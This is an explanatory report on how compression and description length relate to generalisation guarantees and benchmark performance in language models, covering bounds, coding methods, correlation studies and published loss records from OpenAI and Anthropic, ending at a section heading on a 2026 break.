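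The Occam bound applies to new data of the same kind as the training data. But a language model learns to predict web text, and people then use it for other tasks, such as classifying reviews. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to explain why this works in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. He said that learning from labelled examples must succeed if a mathematical condition is met, but that without labels a developer optimises one objective while caring about another, so it isn't obvious why this should help at all.

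His answer, according to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, begins with two files. X is a large collection of unlabelled data and Y is the data for the task. A good enough compressor that gets both files together will use patterns in X to save bits on Y. The saving measures what the files have in common:

shared structure = bits for X alone + bits for Y alone − bits for X and Y together

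If X takes 100 MB, Y takes 10 MB and the two together take 104 MB, they share 6 MB of structure. Once the receiver has X, Y takes 4 MB more.

Sutskever then defines regret as how much better another method could have used X. The shortest program for the data has almost no regret, because another compressor can beat it by at most the length of that compressor's own code. Nobody can compute this ideal, but a deep network is a kind of small computer, and Sutskever sees training as a search through the programs it can run. In his view, larger networks come closer to the ideal, which might be why they work better.

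He acknowledged that the argument still needs a lot of hand-waving. It depends on X and Y having something in common, because X can't help with Y if X is pure noise. We also can't measure how close a real network comes to the ideal. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts an audience member's objection that the order of the data matters when training a network but doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity.

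As evidence, Sutskever cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a Transformer learned to predict the next pixel of an image. Models that predicted pixels better also had internal features more useful for classifying images. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it fell short of the best unsupervised methods on the larger ImageNet. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that compression is the reason the features were useful.

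Researchers can prove a more modest version. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 bound by Zakerinia and colleagues for several tasks learned together. It has the same form as the Occam bound, but K is now the length of a joint code for all the task models, including any part they share, and n is the total number of examples. With ten tasks of 100,000 examples each, the bound adds 0.19 to the training error if every task has its own 10,000-bit model. If the tasks share a 10,000-bit part and need only 1,000 more bits each, the joint code shrinks from 100,000 bits to 20,000 and the bound adds 0.08.

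Lotfi and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. They could guarantee an error of at most 35% when they started from pretrained weights, but only at most 72%, which is worse than guessing, when they started from random weights. The pretrained weights don't count towards the description's length because they were fixed before anyone looked at the task's data.

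### Random labels and the first useful bounds for networks

For a long time, guarantees of this kind were useless for neural networks. Arora points out in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning* that very large networks predict better than smaller ones, even though they can fit random data, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. This contradicts the old rule of thumb that a model with far more parameters than examples would overfit.

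That experiment was a serious problem for the bounds of the time, which depended on how many different labellings a type of network could fit. A network that can fit random labels can fit almost any labels, so those bounds were vacuous. They were also the same for a network that had learned to recognise digits and one of the same type that had memorised noise.

Code length can distinguish learning real labels from memorizing random ones, as in Blier and Ollivier's test. A model that reproduces a million random yes-or-no labels takes about a million bits to describe, so the Occam bound adds 0.59 to its training error of zero. The bound therefore guarantees nothing better than guessing, which is correct because the labels of new examples would be random too. A much shorter model may fit real labels, which would reduce the bound.

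To use this, researchers had to find short codes for real networks. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their bounds apply to stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random from a learned distribution.

### Bounds for language models

Language models added two further difficulties. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated each document as one example. The loss also has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. To cap the loss on any token, they mixed a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

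They also had to make the model extremely short. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, starting from random weights that the receiver can recreate from a seed. Training could change those weights only through a much smaller set of adjustable numbers. They tried sets of 5,000 to 200,000, rounded each number to one of a few values, and compressed the result with arithmetic coding. Their method, SubLoRA, combines two ways of restricting the changes, low-rank updates (LoRA) and a random subspace. These are the results in bits per token:

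| Training method | Guaranteed loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank updates only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Guessing uniformly takes 15.62 bits per token, so the first three guarantees are non-vacuous. They gave the first proof of its kind that a language model had learned something that carries over to new text. But the model they covered often produced ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary GPT-2 was vacuous.

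Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed this restriction by counting tokens instead of documents. There are far more tokens, so a much longer model can still have few bits per example. They rounded Meta's existing LLaMA2 models to 2 bits per weight and tested them on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion bits, or one bit for every 86 tokens. Its loss was guaranteed to be at most 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the guaranteed limit was 6.39.

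Counting tokens gives a narrower guarantee. It covers only how well the model would predict new next tokens from the source after contexts already in the dataset. This is still a real test, because most contexts have many plausible continuations, but it doesn't guarantee performance on new documents.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied how such guarantees change as models grow. They used the open Pythia models after each had seen about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best balance between model size and data for a fixed computing budget. At that ratio, storing the weights at 4 bits each takes the same number of bits per training token for every model size. They proved a bound whose main term is proportional to this number rather than to its square root, which makes the bound much tighter when the number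 is far below one.

In a typical case with 3-bit weights, the estimated gap between training loss and guaranteed loss was about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss was about 2 nats, and random guessing would give about 11. The gap shrank as the models grew, because larger models lost less accuracy from rounding their weights and their losses varied less from token to token.

### Shorter codes for larger models

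Rounding the weights gives a code that gets longer as the network gets larger, even if the network has learned very little. A prequential code doesn't have this problem, but it must describe the exact training data, including the random detail that the model never learns. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids both problems.

The method uses a teacher model, which trains on real data, and a student model, which is the one to be encoded and trains only on text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a random seed. The sender uses the teacher to choose one, transmits its number, and trains the student on it. The receiver has the same student and seed, so it can recreate the chosen batch from its number and repeat the training.

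If the teacher and student make identical predictions, the sender can use the first candidate, and its number takes almost no bits. If their KL divergence for the batch is ten bits, the sender must consider about a thousand candidates, and the number takes about ten bits. The code therefore uses bits only for information from the teacher that the student doesn't already contain.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the total came to about one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and typical variation in the loss, Qiu and colleagues' bound then limits the gap to about 0.7 nats per token, compared with about 2.1 at four bits per parameter. Their guarantees were better than 4-bit rounding could give even if rounding did not harm the model. Larger students also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold.

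The code also detects memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the guarantee was best after about one pass and then worsened.

These figures are for the student, which has learned from the teacher's selections, not for a model trained in the ordinary way. Producing the actual code would take far too long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without writing it out, which is enough for the bound, but the method isn't yet a practical way to send a model.

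### Solving puzzles by compressing them

In all this work, researchers trained a model to predict and then measured its description length. Liao and Gu instead made description length the training objective. Their system, CompressARC, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow the same hidden rule, and the solver must produce the output grid for a new input.

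CompressARC searches for a short program that prints the whole puzzle. The program must reproduce the known grids exactly, but it can print anything for the missing one. Liao and Gu expect the shortest program to fill in the missing grid according to the puzzle's rule, because an answer that broke the rule would take extra bits to describe.

CompressARC feeds random numbers through a small network, which outputs a probability for each colour in each cell. Training adjusts the network and the choice of random numbers for 2,000 steps to reduce the total of two bit counts: the bits needed to pick out useful random numbers instead of typical ones, and the bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known cells. The program then reads the missing grid from the network's output.

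The network has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from scratch and trains only on that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, lists the work as the third-place paper. Other systems score much higher with more data. Liao and Gu cite 40.3% for a network trained on many ARC puzzles and 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, although o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles.

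In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. Liao and Gu looked at where CompressARC stored information after training. Of 18 groups of numbers, 14 had fallen to zero bits. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to compression. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle as equally likely, and has built-in operations for things like shifting a pattern by one cell. It fails where the right operation is missing, for example when it has to extend a pattern over a long distance. The sum it minimises also leaves out the network's weights. An ordinary image network trained on the same single puzzles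 solved only 0.75%, but it lacked both the special design and the compression objective, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### A long model can still predict well

The Occam bound implies that a short model that fits the data will generalise, but a long model may generalise too. In the GPT-2 experiment, the ordinary model had by far the worst guarantee but by far the best loss on held-out text. The model with the best guarantee wrote ungrammatical sentences.

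This is partly due to the codes used. A bound uses the shortest description anyone has found, and a much shorter one may exist. The 2024 bounds were worse for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 than for the 7-billion one, but Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can have shorter descriptions at the same loss. A bound may therefore be vacuous mainly because the compression method missed a shorter description of the network.

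Better codes won't remove the problem entirely, because some useful knowledge takes a long description. A model that has learned a telephone directory can't be described briefly, since the numbers follow no pattern, but it will correctly answer new questions about the people in it. Much of what a language model learns, such as names and dates, is probably like this.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and the bound holds for any language fixed before anyone sees the data. If we chose the language afterwards, we could assign a one-bit codeword to whichever model fit the data best, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

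Even when the language is fixed in advance, the choice of language makes a large difference. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. One of these models has 8 billion parameters, but its entire description can take 80 bits: a 2-bit number for each of its 32 layers and 16 bits for a common scale. With only 792 examples, the plain Occam bound would add 0.19 for those 80 bits, and Lamb and colleagues use a tighter bound.

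The description is so short because the language includes the original 8-billion-parameter model. "Simple" here means close to an existing safety model, which isn't the usual meaning, but the guarantee is still valid. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, it put the error rate at no more than 17% to 23%, depending on the model. Models fine-tuned in the standard way had error rates 2 to 7 percentage points lower on test data, but their descriptions were at least 800,000 bits long and their guarantees were vacuous.

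A badly chosen description language makes the bound loose without making it false. If the data had no regularities that the language could express briefly, every short model would have high training error. A tight guarantee is therefore evidence that the language suits the data. This is a better reply than the common one that switching languages adds at most the length of an interpreter, because for a particular dataset that length can be larger than everything else in the bound. The theorem doesn't explain why the languages people choose in advance so often suit the world.

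### New situations

All these guarantees apply only to data from the same source as the training data. For the safety models, Lamb and colleagues specify that the guarantee no longer holds after a change to the chatbot that the model judges, the chatbot's instructions, or the kinds of question people ask it.

Suppose a model learns addition from sums with answers below 100. Ordinary addition fits the data, and so does a rule that adds correctly when the answer is below 100 and otherwise answers 5. The second rule is a little longer, so its guarantee is very slightly weaker. Both guarantees are correct, because both rules make no mistakes on new sums with answers below 100. Neither guarantee covers sums with larger answers, such as 70 + 80, where the two rules disagree.

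Solomonoff induction does prefer ordinary addition here, because describing the exception takes extra bits. But this preference is an assumption about the world, built into the initial weights. The case for short descriptions in new situations depends on that assumption, which the Occam bound doesn't support.

### Do trained networks prefer simple rules?

There is some evidence of a similar assumption in neural networks. Among the many functions that fit the training data, training tends to find simple ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Lotfi and colleagues mention a 2023 finding by Goldblum and colleagues that language models give higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, even when their weights are still random. If so, the preference comes partly from the network's design and not only from the data.

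In a 2024 study, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues tested how compression affects what a network has already learned. They trained some GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short formulas, and others on random sequences of the same integers. As they rounded the weights more and more coarsely, accuracy collapsed much sooner on the random sequences, which suggests that the networks had stored the patterns in fewer bits than the random numbers.

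A network can also become simpler during training. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts getting new ones right. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked the complexity of such networks with a measure based on lossy compression. Complexity rose while the network memorised and fell when it began to generalise. Without regularisation, a constraint that discourages complicated solutions, complexity stayed high and the network never generalised. However, these were small networks trained on tasks with an exact rule to find, and web text has no comparably exact rule.

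Simplicity bias helps explain why networks with billions of parameters don't just memorise, and it gives some reason to expect ordinary addition over the rule with the exception. Whether it also favours systems that pursue goals is a separate question. Simplicity bias doesn't ensure that the simple rule is the right one. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, "green background" may well be a shorter rule than anything about the shape of a cow. A network that learned this rule would have a low error and a valid guarantee for more photographs of the same kind, but it would fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

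## Do models that compress better also do better on tasks, and in which domains?

Models that compress text better also tend to do better on tasks. The link is very strong across models that differ a lot in quality, but much weaker among models of similar quality, on single benchmarks, and where the compressed text has little to do with the task. Researchers found this by measuring loss and task performance on the same models. They had to measure it because a low loss on web pages guarantees, at most, a low loss on more web pages, and there is no theorem showing that it brings skills such as answering exam questions, repairing programs or solving mathematics problems.

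### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that ability rises in a straight line with compression. They tested 31 public base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and defined "intelligence" as the average score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They tested the 19 general-purpose models on all 12 benchmarks, the nine programming models only on the coding ones, and the three mathematics models only on the mathematical ones.

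Huang and colleagues chose text that roughly matched the benchmarks in each area: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for coding, and research papers for mathematics. They used the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured bits per character and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context makes the next token easier to predict.

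| Area | Text to compress (characters) | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | 98 million | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | 101 million | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| All three | average of the above | 12 | −0.931 | 3.1 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as bits fell. The typical error is how far a model's score typically lies from the fitted line, in percentage points. Rewording the questions can shift a benchmark score by several points, so the fit could not have been much closer. Mixtral and Jamba, which have unusual architectures, fitted the line as well as the ordinary Transformers did.

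A model's compression score is also stable and takes little text to measure. The correlation between compression and scores on knowledge tasks stopped improving at about 3 million characters of text, and drawing a new random sample of web pages changed a model's compression score by about 0.002 bits per character.

### What the averages hide

A correlation across a wide range of models is little help in comparing two similar ones. On knowledge, the six models in the largest size class needed between 0.527 and 0.568 bits per character and scored between 61.0 and 63.2. The correlation among those six is only about −0.3. This is weak evidence, because there are only six models and their scores are nearly equal, but developers who compare their best models usually face the same problem.

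The gaps in coding are larger. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter general model and Meta's Llama 2 70B compress Python almost equally well, at 0.280 and 0.287 bits per character, but they score 43.0 and 30.4 on coding benchmarks. Jamba compresses Python better than the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (0.244 against 0.262) but scores 11 points lower. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek-Coder models were trained on private data resembling the benchmarks, though they had no reliable way to check.

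They left the three Qwen models, from Alibaba, out of the fit for mathematics. These models gave unusually high probabilities to the least likely tokens in two of the benchmarks, a sign that the questions were in their training data. The three models scored roughly 9, 12 and 15 points above the fitted line. Including them would weaken the correlation from −0.953 to about −0.89.

The format of the questions mattered even more. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Huang and colleagues showed the models each question without its options and took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, which produced a correlation of −0.890. With the options shown, as is standard, the correlation weakened to −0.66. The Qwen and Yi models gained nearly 20 points on average from the standard format, while Falcon 7B lost 14. Huang and colleagues think some developers had trained their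 models for multiple-choice tests. That is plausible and a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it also means that the linear relationship between compression and scores depends partly on decisions about which models and formats to count.

The correlation also depends on which text the models compress. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.62 between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and −0.83 between knowledge scores and compression of Python code. On a test where models solve word problems by writing short programs, scores had a correlation of −0.73 with compression of Python and −0.79 with compression of mathematical papers, but −0.93 with compression of a mixture of the two. A compression score therefore predicts ability best when we already know which texts draw on the same skills as the task.

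### A line or a curve?

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the coding comparison on newer models and at first found no clear relationship, which they blamed on the benchmarks. Base models often write placeholders such as "todo" instead of code, or format their answers in ways the scoring program can't read. Some developers also mix instructions and answers into pretraining, which raises scores without necessarily making the model better at programming.

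To compare the models fairly, Xuyang and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each one on the same 4,995 examples, drawn from sources the models had probably already seen. They wanted to teach only the answer format, so they stopped as soon as fewer than 1% of a model's answers were empty. On one benchmark, this reduced the number of empty answers that StarCoder2-3B, a small model, gave from 136 to 1.

They also broadened the benchmarks and the compression data. The benchmarks covered writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. The compression data was 17 million characters from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended, with near-copies of older code removed.

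The logarithm of the average score then fell on a straight line against bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956:

log(score) = a − b × bits per character

Under this formula, saving a given number of bits always multiplies the score by the same factor. If saving 0.05 bits raised a score from 20% to 30%, saving another 0.05 would raise it to 45%, whereas a straight line would give 40%. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.

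Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for this curve and 0.115 for a straight line. These figures are weak evidence for the curve, because an error in the logarithm of a score is in different units from an error in the score itself, and they don't say whether they converted one to the other. The two shapes are also hard to tell apart over a narrow range of models. The difference matters mostly for forecasting the next model, because under the curve, further savings bring larger and larger gains.

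The fit here also depended on averaging. It was clearly worse for each kind of task on its own, especially repair, which had few test cases. It was also worse for the database language SQL than for Python. Results on one multilingual benchmark didn't fit such a curve, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family there, only because of its results in C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that the fit isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression score.

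### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Both studies compared finished models from many developers, which differ in their data, design and tokenizers. Du, Zeng and colleagues kept all three fixed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested many of them repeatedly during training.

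Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994.

On four of the 12 tests, however, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and below that their scores climbed steadily. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues think this happened because these tests are harder. RACE, a reading test, has the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but scores on it improved from the start. Its answers are in a passage that the model has just read.

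Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. MMLU scores are flat for models with losses above 2.2 and rise below that, so someone who had studied only the higher-loss models would have seen no sign of the rise. Further thresholds may exist at lower losses, but Du and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed.

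Loss is an average over every token, which helps explain how an ability can change a lot while the loss barely changes. If one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, a model that raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes far better at arithmetic, but its loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats per token.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own text and tokenizer. They warn that losses from different training corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest testing all models on one public set of texts with a correction for vocabulary. Even then, models trained differently may have equal loss but unequal ability. They cite earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning because their architectures differed. They also found that Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, early in its training, did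 worse than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss, although smoothing in the published curves might explain this.

### From probabilities to right answers

A multiple-choice score depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options as well as on the probability of the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The right answer takes 1.32 bits to encode either way, so we can't distinguish the two cases by its code length.

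Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost in this way in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For each question, they checked how closely the results of models from five families followed the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is a reasonable stand-in for loss here because loss falls very predictably as training computation increases.

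On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one reduced this share to about 40%, and turning the probabilities into right or wrong answers reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

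These fluctuations don't simply cancel out over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them had a higher probability than the right answer, which varies by question. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tended to rise together as models grew. That would happen if larger models got better at predicting what any answer looks like, right or wrong.

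This is relevant to the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. An earlier explanation for sudden jumps in ability was that accuracy gives no partial credit, so it hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues tested this with two smoother measures on MMLU and C-Eval, and the threshold remained. But both measures appear to compare the right option with the wrong ones, since they start at the level of an even guess among four. The raw probability of the right answer could therefore have been rising before the threshold. If so, researchers might be able to predict the threshold, though it would still matter to anyone who needs correct answers.

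### One average over 546 kinds of text

An average loss can also hide large differences between types of text. *Paloma*, a benchmark by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), divides 124 million tokens of English and code into 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages, and measures perplexity separately on each.

One model had a perplexity of 14 on a collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another collection that overlaps with it, or 3.8 bits per token against 18.6. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model did far worse than uniform guessing on the second collection. Magnusson and colleagues point out that such differences can come from how the collectors processed the text rather than from what the papers are about, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the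 model knew one collection's subject matter better.

This could be easy to miss in an overall average. If 1% of a test set took 18.6 bits per token and the rest took 3.8, the average would be about 3.95 bits, a perplexity of 15.5. A slightly weaker model with no such gap could have the same score.

To find out where gaps like this come from, Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training corpus. Those trained only on filtered web pages fitted some domains erratically, and more training didn't reliably help. Most of the total loss came from a small number of very common strings, so a model can lower its average loss noticeably by predicting those better. Magnusson and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model that fits a domain better has more of the skills that writers in that domain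 value, since a lower loss on a poetry forum, for example, might come from learning where the line breaks go.

### Text models that compress pictures and speech

The broadest test of a language model's compression is to have it compress something other than text. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, on a gigabyte of image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, both cut into 2,048-byte pieces. Each image piece was a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel.

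According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. The results table gives 48.0% and 21.0%, with no explanation for the difference. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed better than PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats for images and sound. The figures below are from the table.

| Compressor | Images | Speech |
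|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,048% | 14,021% |
| PNG for images, FLAC for speech | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% |

Chinchilla would have to compress roughly 1.3 terabytes of similar patches before the space it saved over PNG exceeded the size of its weights. So the result has no practical use for storing pictures, but it is still surprising that a text model could predict them at all.

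Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so if the last few values were 118, 119, 119 and 121, the next is probably close to 120. A model that has learned from text to continue patterns can use this regularity without identifying the numbers as a picture or recognising what the picture shows. Consistent with this explanation, compression improved over the course of each piece, as the model had more preceding data to use.

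A small test of image completion supports the same conclusion. Chinchilla was given the left half of each row of a photograph and generated the right half. Its output looked less noisy than gzip's but was still incoherent, and it got worse further from the real pixels. The model had captured little beyond local texture. Its training data may also have included some images or sounds, encoded as text on web pages, although Delétang and colleagues think this is unlikely.

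In-context learning of this kind is a valuable general skill. When someone continues a number sequence in an unfamiliar notation, that is evidence of their reasoning but not of their knowledge of the subject. Similarly, Chinchilla's score on speech is not evidence that it could recognise spoken words.

Small models don't seem to have this skill to the same degree. The small Transformer in the table, which compressed Wikipedia well, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. It had trained on only 100 MB of text, so Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, checked whether more data would help. They trained small models on 165 GB of raw bytes from text, images or sound, or mixtures of these. They tested the models on a gigabyte of each type, from sources the models hadn't seen, and included the weights, at most 40 MB, in the compressed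 size.

The small models beat the standard compressors on the types of data they were trained on. The best reduced sound to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Training on text, images and sound together made a model only slightly worse at each. But the small models did worse than standard compressors on a type of data missing from their training. Training on one type hardly helped with another, even when both were in the training data. A model trained on 33 GB of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text mixed with an equal amount of sound or imagery.

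Transfer to new types of data may require a much larger model, since Chinchilla managed it and the smaller models didn't. But Chinchilla's training text was also far more varied, with books, code and many kinds of websites, so size may not be the cause. Chinchilla also had an easier test, because its results no longer hold up when the size of its weights is included. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusion to the model sizes and types of data they tested.

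### Scoring efficiency and whole systems

Larger models usually compress better but cost more to run. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, combine the two in one score:

information capacity = (uncompressed bits per token − code length per token + offset) ÷ log₂(operations per token)

The operations are the arithmetic steps the model performs for each token. Because the formula uses their base-2 logarithm, doubling the computation adds only one to the denominator. For example, a model might compress tokens of 4.5 bytes, or 36 bits, to 3 bits each. The offset for mixed text is −24, so the numerator is 36 − 3 − 24 = 9. With 14 billion operations per token, typical of a model with 7 billion parameters, the denominator is 33.7 and the score is 0.27. A related model that needs twice the computation must save another 0.27 bits per token to get the same score.

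Yuan and colleagues computed this score for 56 open models on five sets of text. They found that models of different sizes in the same series had nearly the same score, which would let a developer predict a large model's compression from a small one's. This is partly because they chose the offset to make the scores match. Without it, the scores fell steadily as models grew. Still, one offset per dataset worked for many different series, which is informative. They also report that the score correlates with benchmark results, and that many models are much more efficient in some languages than in others.

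The score depends heavily on the tokenizer. If the tokens in the example were 5% longer and the model needed the same number of bits per byte, the numerator would rise by about 1.65, enough to offset six doublings of computation. Yuan and colleagues want this effect, because longer tokens mean fewer steps to process the same text. But a high information capacity may then reflect how little computation a model uses per byte of text more than how well it predicts.

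*Agentic System as Compressor* extends compression scoring from single models to whole agent systems, in which a model works with tools and other software. Such a score would measure something closer to what people use than a base model's loss does, but it would not isolate what the model itself had learned.

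## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own loss records show?

Most studies of compression and ability use open models, because developers of closed models rarely reveal their losses. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026. Its models became far more capable during the flat years too, which is the main reason Kaplan thinks loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development.

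### OpenAI's thirteen base models

Pachocki thinks modern AI techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, the most important thing to track is how compressors improve. He admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify that.

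OpenAI scored 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of its training data. According to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, OpenAI prefers private data because training data often contain the questions in public benchmarks. The company had tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

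overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses that Pachocki gives. A Chinese report by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, describes the abilities he associates with each.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | effective step-by-step reasoning |
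| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | later models | major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | later models | solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | forecast | new abilities that nobody can yet test for |

If the losses are in nats per token, the unit in Raschka's explanation of OpenAI's chart, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers perplexity by 14%, from 2.48 to 2.14. In bits, the loss falls from 1.31 to 1.10 per token, so the newer model would compress the same code into about 16% less space if both models split it into the same tokens. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 40% to 47%. If the losses are instead in bits, the perplexities are 1.88 and 1.69.

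A large gain on a few hard tokens can have little effect on the average over all tokens, because much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, is easy even for a weak model. This may be why the change looks small for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems.

Pachocki forecasts that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is almost exactly one bit per token. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because AI has started to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. He also expects methods for aligning and monitoring models to fall behind.

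The forecast doesn't specify the abilities, so it will be hard to prove wrong. OpenAI matched the earlier abilities to losses only after it had seen both. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. Du and colleagues had better grounds for their threshold of 2.2, since they kept the data, design and tokenizer fixed, while OpenAI's models span four years of changes in training. The models that solved the mathematical problems had also gone through the reinforcement learning of 2026, so we can't tell how much of their success came from a base loss of 0.76.

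### The break in early 2026

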